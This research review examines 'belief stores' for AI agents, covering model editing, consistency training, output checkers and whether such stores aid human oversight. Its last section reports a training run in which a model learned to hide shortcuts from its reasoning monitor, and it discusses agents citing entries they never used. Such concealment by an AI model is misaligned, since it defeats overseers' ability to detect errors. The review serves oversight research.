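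Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, treated editing as belief revision and listed twelve open problems. Several concern whether language models have beliefs that can be edited. A model trained on many authors may imitate different people in different contexts, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. A model may instead be more like a database, with consistency left to the people who fill it. Models are not trained to revise their views over time, so there is no obvious reason why a few steps of training on a new answer would lead to a rational revision. A model can also express confidence either in its wording or in the probabilities it gives to words, and an edit may change one without the other. Another listed problem, at least as serious for a belief store, is that an edit usually consists of a bare statement, so the weights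 receive the claim without its source or evidence.

To measure how far editing falls short, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on sentences about 100,000 facts, some of which made others more likely. A person's place of education, for example, affected their probable occupation:

p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | person), summed over all schools

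If an edit changes the school, this formula gives the new probability of each occupation. The edited model always gave the new answer about the school, but when a related answer should also have changed, it was right 1 percent of the time. It also failed to conclude that the edited sentence "is true" when asked in that form. The model was tiny and had not learned what "and", "or" and "not" meant before the edits, so larger models may do better. Still, an edit that changes a but not d would be useless for customs forms.

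Later tests on larger models found a more basic fault. Many editing methods find the point in the network where the subject's name most affects the answer, and then solve for a small change Δ to the weights W there:

choose Δ to minimise ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖

Here k is the network's internal state at the subject's name, and m is a state that would produce the desired answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such methods on four datasets. After an edit to make a French actress's mother tongue English, the models completed both "her mother language is" and "her mother language is not" with "English". When the edit said that her language was *not* English, they still answered "English". The methods seem to link a name to a word and ignore most of the sentence between them. A company that used one to record "the certificate is not valid" could make its agent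 more likely to call the certificate valid.

Giving the model the new fact in its prompt works better than changing its weights. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compared methods on RippleEdits, which tests whether a model also gets the consequences of an edit right. With Qwen2.5-7B, retrieving the new fact into the prompt scored 0.44, while the weight-changing methods ROME, AlphaEdit and WISE scored between 0.14 and 0.17.

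A store about 500 suppliers would need many edits, and repeated edits cause further problems. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model with 4 billion parameters twenty invented facts, one at a time. When they trained each fact by repeating one statement, the final model answered only 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46 percent correctly. Retention depended almost entirely on how they trained the later facts, so a careless edit about one supplier could damage the model's recall of facts about another. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69 percent of the extra probability that training had given to the original statement. A withdrawn fact might therefore remain in the weights after every test suggests that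 it is gone.

The most successful way to change what a model believes is to train it on many documents that take the new fact for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 generated documents for each new claim, such as the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, and compared this method with AlphaEdit and persuasive prompts on a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Does the model use the fact in related tasks? | Does it keep the fact under challenge? |
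|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Usually | Often not |
| AlphaEdit | Seldom | Seldom |
| Generated documents | Usually | Usually, unless the fact contradicts basic world knowledge |

The challenges included an instruction to reason from first principles and a debate with a second model. The facts in the test were false, so a model that gave them up was right to do so. It may be harder to persuade a model to give up a true entry about a certificate. The result for prompts may therefore be less worrying for belief stores than it looks, even though most stores deliver their entries through prompts.

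*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained on such documents may be playing a role or may hold the belief only in some contexts. The method is also too slow for a store, because every new fact or set of facts needs its own documents and training run.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to accept whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt, which removed the need for a separate training run for each fact. The training documents covered thousands of different facts. On simple questions about facts the model had never seen, the rate at which it acted on the tag without mentioning it rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. Under pressure, the model abandoned the tagged fact more often than models trained on a single fact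 abandoned theirs.

This could suit a belief store, since an overseer would only need to change the text in the tag. However, Sutradhar and Roger wanted realistic false beliefs for safety tests, so they counted an answer as a failure if the model attributed the fact to its prompt. The untrained model scored close to zero on most of their tests, largely because it cited its source when it went along with a fact. Citing the source is better for oversight. The trained model presented the fact as its own knowledge and sometimes invented supporting authorities, which would make a customs decision very hard to audit. A version for belief stores should reward the model for both following the entry and citing it.

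### Training for consistency with rules

Instead of teaching a model individual facts, developers can train it to respect the connections between them. A common tool is semantic loss, which *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) describes as a penalty for answers that break a rule. It treats the model's answers as probabilities and adds up the probability of every combination of true and false that satisfies the rule:

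semantic loss = −log(total probability of the combinations that satisfy the rule)

Suppose that, for the rule a → d, the model gives the certificate a 0.9 probability of being valid and the exemption a 0.3 probability of applying. Only a valid certificate without an exemption breaks the rule. If the two answers are treated as independent, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the rule holds with probability 0.37 and the loss is about 0.99.

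Training could reduce this loss to 0.09 by raising the probability of d to 0.9, or to 0.07 by lowering the probability of a to 0.1. The rule alone does not determine which belief should change, so developers have to train on the store's facts as well as its rules.

*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) applied semantic loss to Macaw-Large, a question-answering model. The model became more accurate and more consistent on facts outside the training set, and it also beat ConCoRD, an earlier method that corrects a model's answers afterwards. Ordinary training on the same facts worked badly because about 90 percent of the statements were false, and the model learned to call nearly everything false. With only 5 to 10 percent of the data, semantic loss also did better than ordinary training on unseen consequences.

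The improvement carries over to new facts only if they closely resemble the training facts. Training on rules about existing suppliers may well help with a new supplier, but there is less reason to expect it to help with drug approvals. The method also becomes less exact when a model writes whole sentences, because there are too many possible outputs to add up. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) addresses this by applying the constraint only to outputs close to one the model has just produced. This makes the calculation feasible but gives little assurance about outputs further away.

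Someone also has to write the rules correctly. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) had language models write them and then used semantic loss to train other networks to follow them. When the rules were right, average accuracy hardly changed, rising by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, though tightly constrained puzzles such as sudoku gained 0.11 to 0.15. One model wrote a rule so strict that it allowed only 2 percent of the valid combinations, and the trained network's consistency fell by 0.23. An overseer could find and delete a bad rule in a belief store, but if a network had already been trained on the rule, deleting it would not remove its effects from the weights.

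Even perfect consistency would not bind the model to the store. A model can believe that the certificate is valid and the exemption applies, which is consistent with a → d but contradicts a store that holds ¬a. Consistency training is most useful as a supplement, for example to stop a model from dropping q when a is no longer supported.

### Checking statements against the store

The remaining approach leaves the network unchanged and checks its output. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for long conversations, in which a model may rely on something the participants have since abandoned. A language model called the Interpreter reads each utterance and classifies it as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, supporting, undermining or revising a claim. A fixed program then applies these operations to a dependency map, which records what each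 claim rests on and whether it still stands. The map resembles a justification network but also records who said what and which claims attack which.

Before the model's next statement goes out, the checker links it to a record c in the map. Write Dep\*(c) for c together with everything it rests on, directly or indirectly, and S for the records that still stand. The statement is grounded if

Dep\*(c) ⊆ S

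The program tests a statement by following the recorded links back from its matching record, stopping if it reaches a record that no longer stands. A statement with no matching record fails automatically. The test takes time proportional to the size of the map and makes no calls to a language model. Following the links in the other direction gives the affected set, which is everything that rests directly or indirectly on a withdrawn record. He et al. prove that this set is exactly right for the links in the map.

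In the supplier example, withdrawing a puts d in the affected set, and the checker would flag a statement that the exemption applies. The walk requires every record it reaches to stand, so a single record for the approval q that listed both a and b as support would fail if a were withdrawn, even though b is enough. The company would have to enter q twice, once with the certificate as support and once with the audit. A justification network handles alternative reasons without this duplication.

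He and colleagues also used the map to choose what evidence a model should see before answering, and most of their experiments test this use. They compared it with ordinary retrieval on five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o. In ReviseQA, a model has to re-evaluate a conclusion after each of seven changes to the facts, and the table counts only scenarios in which it got all seven right. The other benchmark, MemAB-FC, supplies a stream of facts, and over a third of them are replaced by later ones. Single-hop questions need one current fact, and multi-hop questions need several.

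| Test | Ordinary retrieval | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 20% |
| ReviseQA, GPT-4o | 24% | 35% |
| MemAB-FC single-hop, range over five models | 46–95% | 94–98% |
| MemAB-FC multi-hop, range over five models | 4–13% | 64–74% |

On longer open-ended conversations, the map raised the score from 0.202 to 0.249 when someone had later revised a relevant premise, but made no significant difference when every premise still stood. These gains come from better evidence, so they don't measure how many wrong statements the checker would stop.

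For the results in the table, the benchmarks supplied the map's updates in structured form. When GPT-4o had to extract every update from raw text instead, the results changed by at most 2.3 percentage points on ReviseQA at the two difficulty levels reported, and by at most 1.5 points on the shorter MemAB-FC streams. That is encouraging, but the changes are explicit in the benchmarks' text. In a scripted conversation among three engineers, the best Interpreter classified 63 percent of turns exactly right. The Interpreters had the most trouble with the turns that matter most for revision, the four that changed the status of a claim or the participants' understanding. None got more than 50 percent of those exactly right. The Interpreters in that test were models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

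With a correct map, following the links all the way found the exact affected set in all 64 test cases, while checking only direct dependents found it in 13. GPT-4o did almost as well when it read the recorded steps itself, getting 61 cases right from a 51,000-token text and all 64 from a short extract. The advantages of using a program to follow the links are that it gives the same answer every time, takes less than a microsecond, and comes with a proof.

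The proof covers the recorded map, not the network. As in a justification network, the recorded reasons may be incomplete or may not be the ones that led the model to its statement. The checker can also link a statement to the wrong record, and He and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot alter the map or the conversation record.

### Why a proof about the whole network is out of reach

Ideally, the company would prove that no input can make the agent contradict the store, for example by claiming the exemption when d has no support. Whether any input can lead a model to a particular behaviour is a satisfiability problem. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) explains that many questions about safety have this form.

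For transformers, the networks behind most language models, the question is extremely hard. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether a simplified transformer with fixed-precision numbers accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, far harder than the NP-complete and co-NP-complete problems of belief revision. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. The problem is this hard because a small transformer can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where N grows with the network's size. The shortest input that triggers a behaviour can therefore be about that long, in which case no short test would reveal the behaviour.

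This result concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out a proof about a particular network. A deployed model also reads a limited amount of text, so the number of possible inputs is finite, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), only a few works address verifying transformers, and the ones it names study robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input alter the output. The company would also have to define mathematically every wording that counts as claiming the exemption, and nobody knows how to do that for ordinary English.

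Each method therefore offers a weaker assurance.

| Method | What the company can show | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Keep facts out of the weights | Performance collapses without the database, so most answers depend on it | That this particular fact did not slip into the weights |
| Rewrite the weights | The model gives the new answer to the questions tested | Its answers to all other questions, and the effect of later edits |
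| Train on rules | The model breaks the rules less often on average | Any single answer |
| Check statements | An approved statement rests on records that still stand | That the records, and the link to the statement, are correct |

For structured actions, the company can do better without proving anything about the network. Suppose only a fixed program can submit customs forms, and it accepts an exemption claim only if d is "in" at the moment of submission. Then the agent cannot file an unsupported claim, whatever the model writes. The program would also reject the form that the agent prepared on Monday and tried to submit after Tuesday's revocation. The guarantee is of the same kind as He and Yu's check on cloud infrastructure, and it depends on the store being right and on the agent having no other way to file. It does not cover an email in which the agent tells a buyer that the exemption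 applies, because the program would need a language model to interpret the email.

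## Whether a belief store makes oversight easier

A program that accepts an exemption claim only when d is "in" can keep unsupported customs forms from going out. Oversight asks for more. The company wants its overseer to find the agent's errors, including ones that nobody wrote a check for, and to find them sooner than she would without a store. The argument that she will do so needs five premises:

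1. The facts that drive the agent's behaviour are in the store.
2. People understand the entries in the same way that the agent uses them.
3. Correcting an entry has predictable effects.
4. Overseers can check enough entries to find the errors that matter.
5. The agent goes on using the store when training or circumstances push it to do otherwise.

Each premise can hold only partly, and partial failures compound. If each of the five premises held for 80 percent of the agent's errors, independently of the others, the overseer would find and fix only about a third of them (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That could still be a large improvement if her alternative is to read raw logs.

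### The case for an explicit model of the world

Some researchers think a safe system needs an explicit model. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that engineers trust a machine because they have a simple theory of how it behaves and tests that confirm the theory, so they can rely on the theory for cases they didn't test. For example, a steam locomotive runs on rails, so engineers can leave fields and beaches out of its safety case. The only complete theory of a neural network is a list of its billions of weights, and the only way to get a prediction from that list is to run the network. Worden concludes that engineers learn only about the case they tested when a network passes a test. Worden therefore argues that the network has to sit inside a controller that can veto its outputs, and that the controller's model of the world has to be symbolic or conventionally engineered so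 that people can prove things about it.

This argument understates what testing can show. If the purchasing agent fills in 1,000 randomly chosen forms without a mistake, the company can be 95 percent confident that the agent's error rate on similar forms is below about 0.3 percent. But forms change, and an attacker doesn't choose them at random, so there is still a good case for a controller.

One of Worden's examples also suggests that readable entries are not enough. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin, and says that 120 correct answers give no reason to trust the next one. Anyone can read every entry in that table. A belief store filled by a language model from thousands of documents would have much the same problem if it held only bare statements. Recorded sources and rules help because they let a person check how each entry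 got there.

In a related proposal from 2023, Doug Lenat and Gary Marcus suggested combining language models with systems like Cyc, a knowledge base of hand-written facts and rules that Lenat had spent decades building, so that people could follow the steps behind an answer. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out more ambitious proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024. These require a world model that predicts what an action will do, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the action is acceptable, assuming the world model is right. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, as Worden describes it, would take no actions itself but would assess those proposed by other systems, giving several possible answers with their probabilities. Bengio plans to build it from neural networks at first. Worden objects that nobody could then prove anything general about it, though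 he accepts that ordinary software could check the proofs a network produces.

A belief store does much less than a world model. It can record that a certificate was revoked, but it does not predict what will happen if the company drops the supplier. That makes it easier to build, since a full world model would, as Worden admits, have to cover human society, where theories predict poorly. But the case for world models only partly supports a belief store, because an agent can do harm through consequences that no entry describes.

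Useful systems have kept explicit records before. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the Robot Scientist programme, which began two decades ago and automated experiments on yeast genetics. It logged its hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form, so people could audit each claim. Of the 24 mostly newer research systems in the paper's survey, 83 percent released their code, but only 38 percent released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. However, purchasing is messier than yeast genetics, which is a narrow field with a well-defined vocabulary.

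### Whether the facts that drive behaviour are in the store

Stored entries can drive an agent's behaviour. *StateWise* (2026) changed one memory record in each of 150 test cases and kept everything else the same. Agents scored 80.7 percent on the main outcome measure with the correct record, 45.3 percent without it, and slightly less than that with a corrupted version. But an overseer needs to know that whatever drives the agent's behaviour has an entry, and this experiment can't show that.

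Much of what drives an agent is not a factual statement, so a belief store does not record it. Two purchasing agents with identical stores could behave quite differently if one cared mainly about price and the other about avoiding disputes with customs. An agent may also have skills or tendencies that no entry describes, such as knowing how to read a tariff schedule or trusting confident emails too much. A supporter can reply that a belief store only has to cover facts. If every relevant entry is right and the customs form is still wrong, the overseer knows to look for the fault in the agent's goals, its skills or an unrecorded assumption. This is useful, but she still has to find out which of them is at fault.

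Another objection is that readable models lose information. A network can represent a supplier through many graded associations, and a few English sentences preserve only some of them. Developers who forced all of an agent's knowledge through such sentences would probably make it less capable, and then be tempted to let it bypass the store. This objection seems right for judgments such as how reliable a supplier would be in a crisis. It is much less convincing for separate facts, such as whether a certificate is valid, which a sentence can state in full. Zhao and colleagues' small models became more accurate when a database held their facts.

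The premise is therefore plausible for outside facts that somebody decided to record, but weak for general knowledge and judgment. Even a complete record of facts and reasons would not be enough to reconstruct what an agent did because, as Wang and colleagues point out, two runs can have the same supporting evidence but different sequences of steps.

### Whether people and the agent read an entry the same way

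An accurate entry can still mislead the overseer if the agent treats it differently from how she would. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an agent that suggested booking campsites automatically when reservations became available, but the user never accepted. Later the agent received a booking request with a $95 non-refundable deposit. When the researchers added an explicit status showing what the user had agreed to, agents based on DeepSeek and Qwen went back to asking for confirmation, but one based on Gemini still went ahead without asking. A person who read that status would expect all three to ask. This is one of five cases chosen as illustrations, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

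An overseer might mark the certificate "disputed" and wrongly assume that the purchasing agent will stop claiming the exemption. The agent may stop under one model but keep claiming it after the company switches to another. The company can reduce this risk by using only a few statuses, writing down what the agent must do in response to each, and repeating the tests whenever it changes models. For customs forms, it can have a fixed program apply the status.

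The meaning of ordinary words is harder to control. If an entry lists the supplier as "approved", the overseer may take this to mean approved for brackets, while the agent orders brake parts. Naming the product would prevent this mistake, but a store written this precisely has more entries to check.

Worden sees a more fundamental problem. Conversation depends on what linguists call common ground, a stable set of facts that both people take for granted, and he argues that language models have no such facts, only patterns of words. This seems too strong, given that all five models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment followed a document every time they were instructed to use only that document. But Du and colleagues found that commands persuade models more than hedged statements do, which suggests that models respond to features of an entry that a human reader would consider irrelevant.

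### Whether corrections have predictable effects

An overseer can correct an agent by telling it that it is wrong or by editing its memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) compared these methods on two personal agents that had saved a user's mistaken claim. The table shows how often the agents failed on later tasks in the same domain.

| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
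| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| Retracting the claim in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| Editing the memory | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Downgrading saved claims globally | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Editing the memory reduced failures by about twice as much as talking to the agent, which is direct evidence for giving the agent a memory that can be edited. But most of the failures remained. They probably had other causes, because the failure rate after editing (30.0 percent) was close to the rate in a single-session comparison (32.6 percent). Prevention was also easier than correction, since one strong instruction not to save the claim worked as well as two rounds of editing afterwards.

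An edit can also keep an agent from fixing an error. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) examined 319 saved states in which an agent had already committed a wrong value to a system outside its own record. Rewriting the failed step as a success gives the agent the correct value but also marks the step as done. The external system still holds the wrong value, and the agent may now have no reason to fix it.

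Suppose the purchasing agent has already filed a customs form that claims the exemption. If the overseer edits the record of the filing to remove the claim, the agent will not file an amendment. She should instead correct the entry about the certificate, leave the record of the filing unchanged, and add a note that the form was wrong. A store that keeps withdrawn entries and their provenance makes this easy. The company should also prevent anyone, including the overseer, from rewriting records of what the agent did.

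Correcting the store does not undo what the agent has already done. Ding and colleagues distinguish reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. They count 27 works on rollback across all three kinds, and say that work on undoing outside effects is even rarer.

The revision engine can list in advance which conclusions will lose their support after a correction, and this list is reliable if the recorded reasons are complete. The network's response is harder to predict, since models often abandon conclusions that still have other support. An overseer can get some warning by restoring a copy of the agent's saved state, making the correction there and watching what the agent does with its pending tasks. This test would be worth the effort for a correction that affects hundreds of orders, but hardly for one that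 only updates an address.

### Whether overseers can check enough entries

A store with 20 entries for each of 500 suppliers has 10,000 entries. In *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers labelled 1,177 steps taken by web agents according to whether each step mattered for checking the agent's answer. This took about 20 hours, or roughly a minute per step. At that rate, checking every entry in the supplier store once would take about 170 hours, more than four working weeks, and many entries would change in the meantime.

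Random sampling helps an overseer estimate the quality of a belief store. If 100 of its 10,000 entries are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error, but about 97 of the 100 errors will probably be outside it. It is better to start from the decisions that matter and follow their justifications back. If the agent claims 40 exemptions a month and each rests on three entries, she can check all of those entries in about two hours. Here a justification network has an advantage over a flat list of facts, though she will still miss anything that has no entry.

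Work by Zhang and colleagues suggests that selecting evidence in this way saves time. On average, only about 3 of the 12 steps in a web agent's log mattered for checking its answer. Their tool, HANSEL, finds the web pages that the agent relied on and displays them as the agent saw them, with filters and search terms in place. In a study with 14 people, it reduced the time and effort needed for the tasks they completed correctly, but this does not establish that they caught more errors. The tool also missed about one in seven relevant pages, and it shows web pages rather than a belief store.

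The study of *MemoSync* is closer to the question. In it, 132 developers used either that tool, an automatic memory, or a memory file they maintained themselves. Each developer worked on two software projects, with two sessions for each. The MemoSync group did significantly better on the tasks and had the highest average agreement between what the developer expected the agent to remember and what it did remember. An exploratory analysis attributed the better agreement mainly to more accurate monitoring. The group checked and changed the memory more often but did not report a higher workload. However, developers in the other two groups could also see the stored memory, so the study supports better tools for inspecting a memory but does not show whether having a store helps. The developers were also supervising their own projects, which is easier than auditing someone else's agent.

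No published experiment seems to have compared overseers who have a belief store with overseers who don't, on how many faults they find and how quickly. For models acting as auditors, the nearest result is from He and colleagues' test. GPT-4o did almost as well with a long text as with a short extract, but the relevant links were explicit in both. A proper test would plant some faults in the store's entries, some in assumptions with no entry, and some in actions that contradict a correct store. If overseers with a store found more faults in the entries but fewer of the other two kinds, the store could leave the company worse off.

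This could happen because a tidy record reassures people. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that plausible explanations can make people think less critically about a system's output, and that additional explanations can take up time without improving decisions. A screen of 500 certificates, each with a source, a date and the status "accepted", may have a similar effect. People already leave much unchecked. Of the 12 developers interviewed for *MemoSync*, 11 rarely read long configuration files in full and couldn't confirm which rules the agent followed, and 10 inspected the agent's code only when something went wrong. An overseer should therefore begin some audits by reading the customs forms before looking at the store.

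Old decisions are harder to audit, and auditing them depends more on the store's design than on the overseer's diligence. Ding and colleagues found far fewer works on auditing than on retrieval. They warn that if a system discards provenance when it condenses its records, no later stage can recover it. Suppose the writer combines the registry's listing and the auditor's report into "supplier in good standing" and deletes the originals. If the registry later turns out to have been wrong all year, nobody can use the store to work out which decisions depended on it.

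Whoever can change the entries may also be able to change the evidence about them. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of traces that would reveal tampering, and none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the complete chain of provenance. Their collection is curated, so it may have missed benchmarks that do. A company can still keep the log where neither the agent nor the purchasing department can edit it.

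### Whether the agent keeps using the store under pressure

Training can unintentionally make a readable record less honest, as Google observed in a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

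Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The same could happen to a belief store if developers trained an agent on the contents of its entries. If they penalised the agent whenever the store contained an unresolved contradiction, it could learn to investigate contradictions or to leave the regulator's notice out. Similarly, an agent rewarded for citing entries may learn to cite an entry that had no part in its decision. In both cases a network writes a record for people to read, training rewards how the record looks, and the network can act without using it.

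The analogy is weaker for facts that come from outside. An auditor has no separate record of what a model left out of its reasoning, but the regulator's notice exists whether or not the writer enters it, and the auditor can compare incoming documents with the store. An agent also can't easily do without the store if that is its only access to the registry, and it gains much less by ignoring the store if a fixed program checks each customs form against it. Many agents receive their store only after training, so training never penalizes the entries. The analogy is closest for an agent's own interpretations, such as "this supplier is low risk", which an auditor can't compare with any outside document.

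Written reasoning was already known to be a fragile source of information. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring it alongside other safety methods and warned that developers' choices could make it less useful. In September 2026, Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. If this continues, overseers will need a readable store more, but they will be less able to see how an agent gets from an entry to an action.

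Training can also make a record more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for how much information it carries about the model's own output. This stage needs no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. It improved monitoring in all three models tested. Their reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor. A developer could try something similar with a belief store by rewarding entries that help an outsider predict what the agent will do. Without evidence that this works for stores, it seems safer to grade the agent on its actions and keep the contents of its entries out of the reward.
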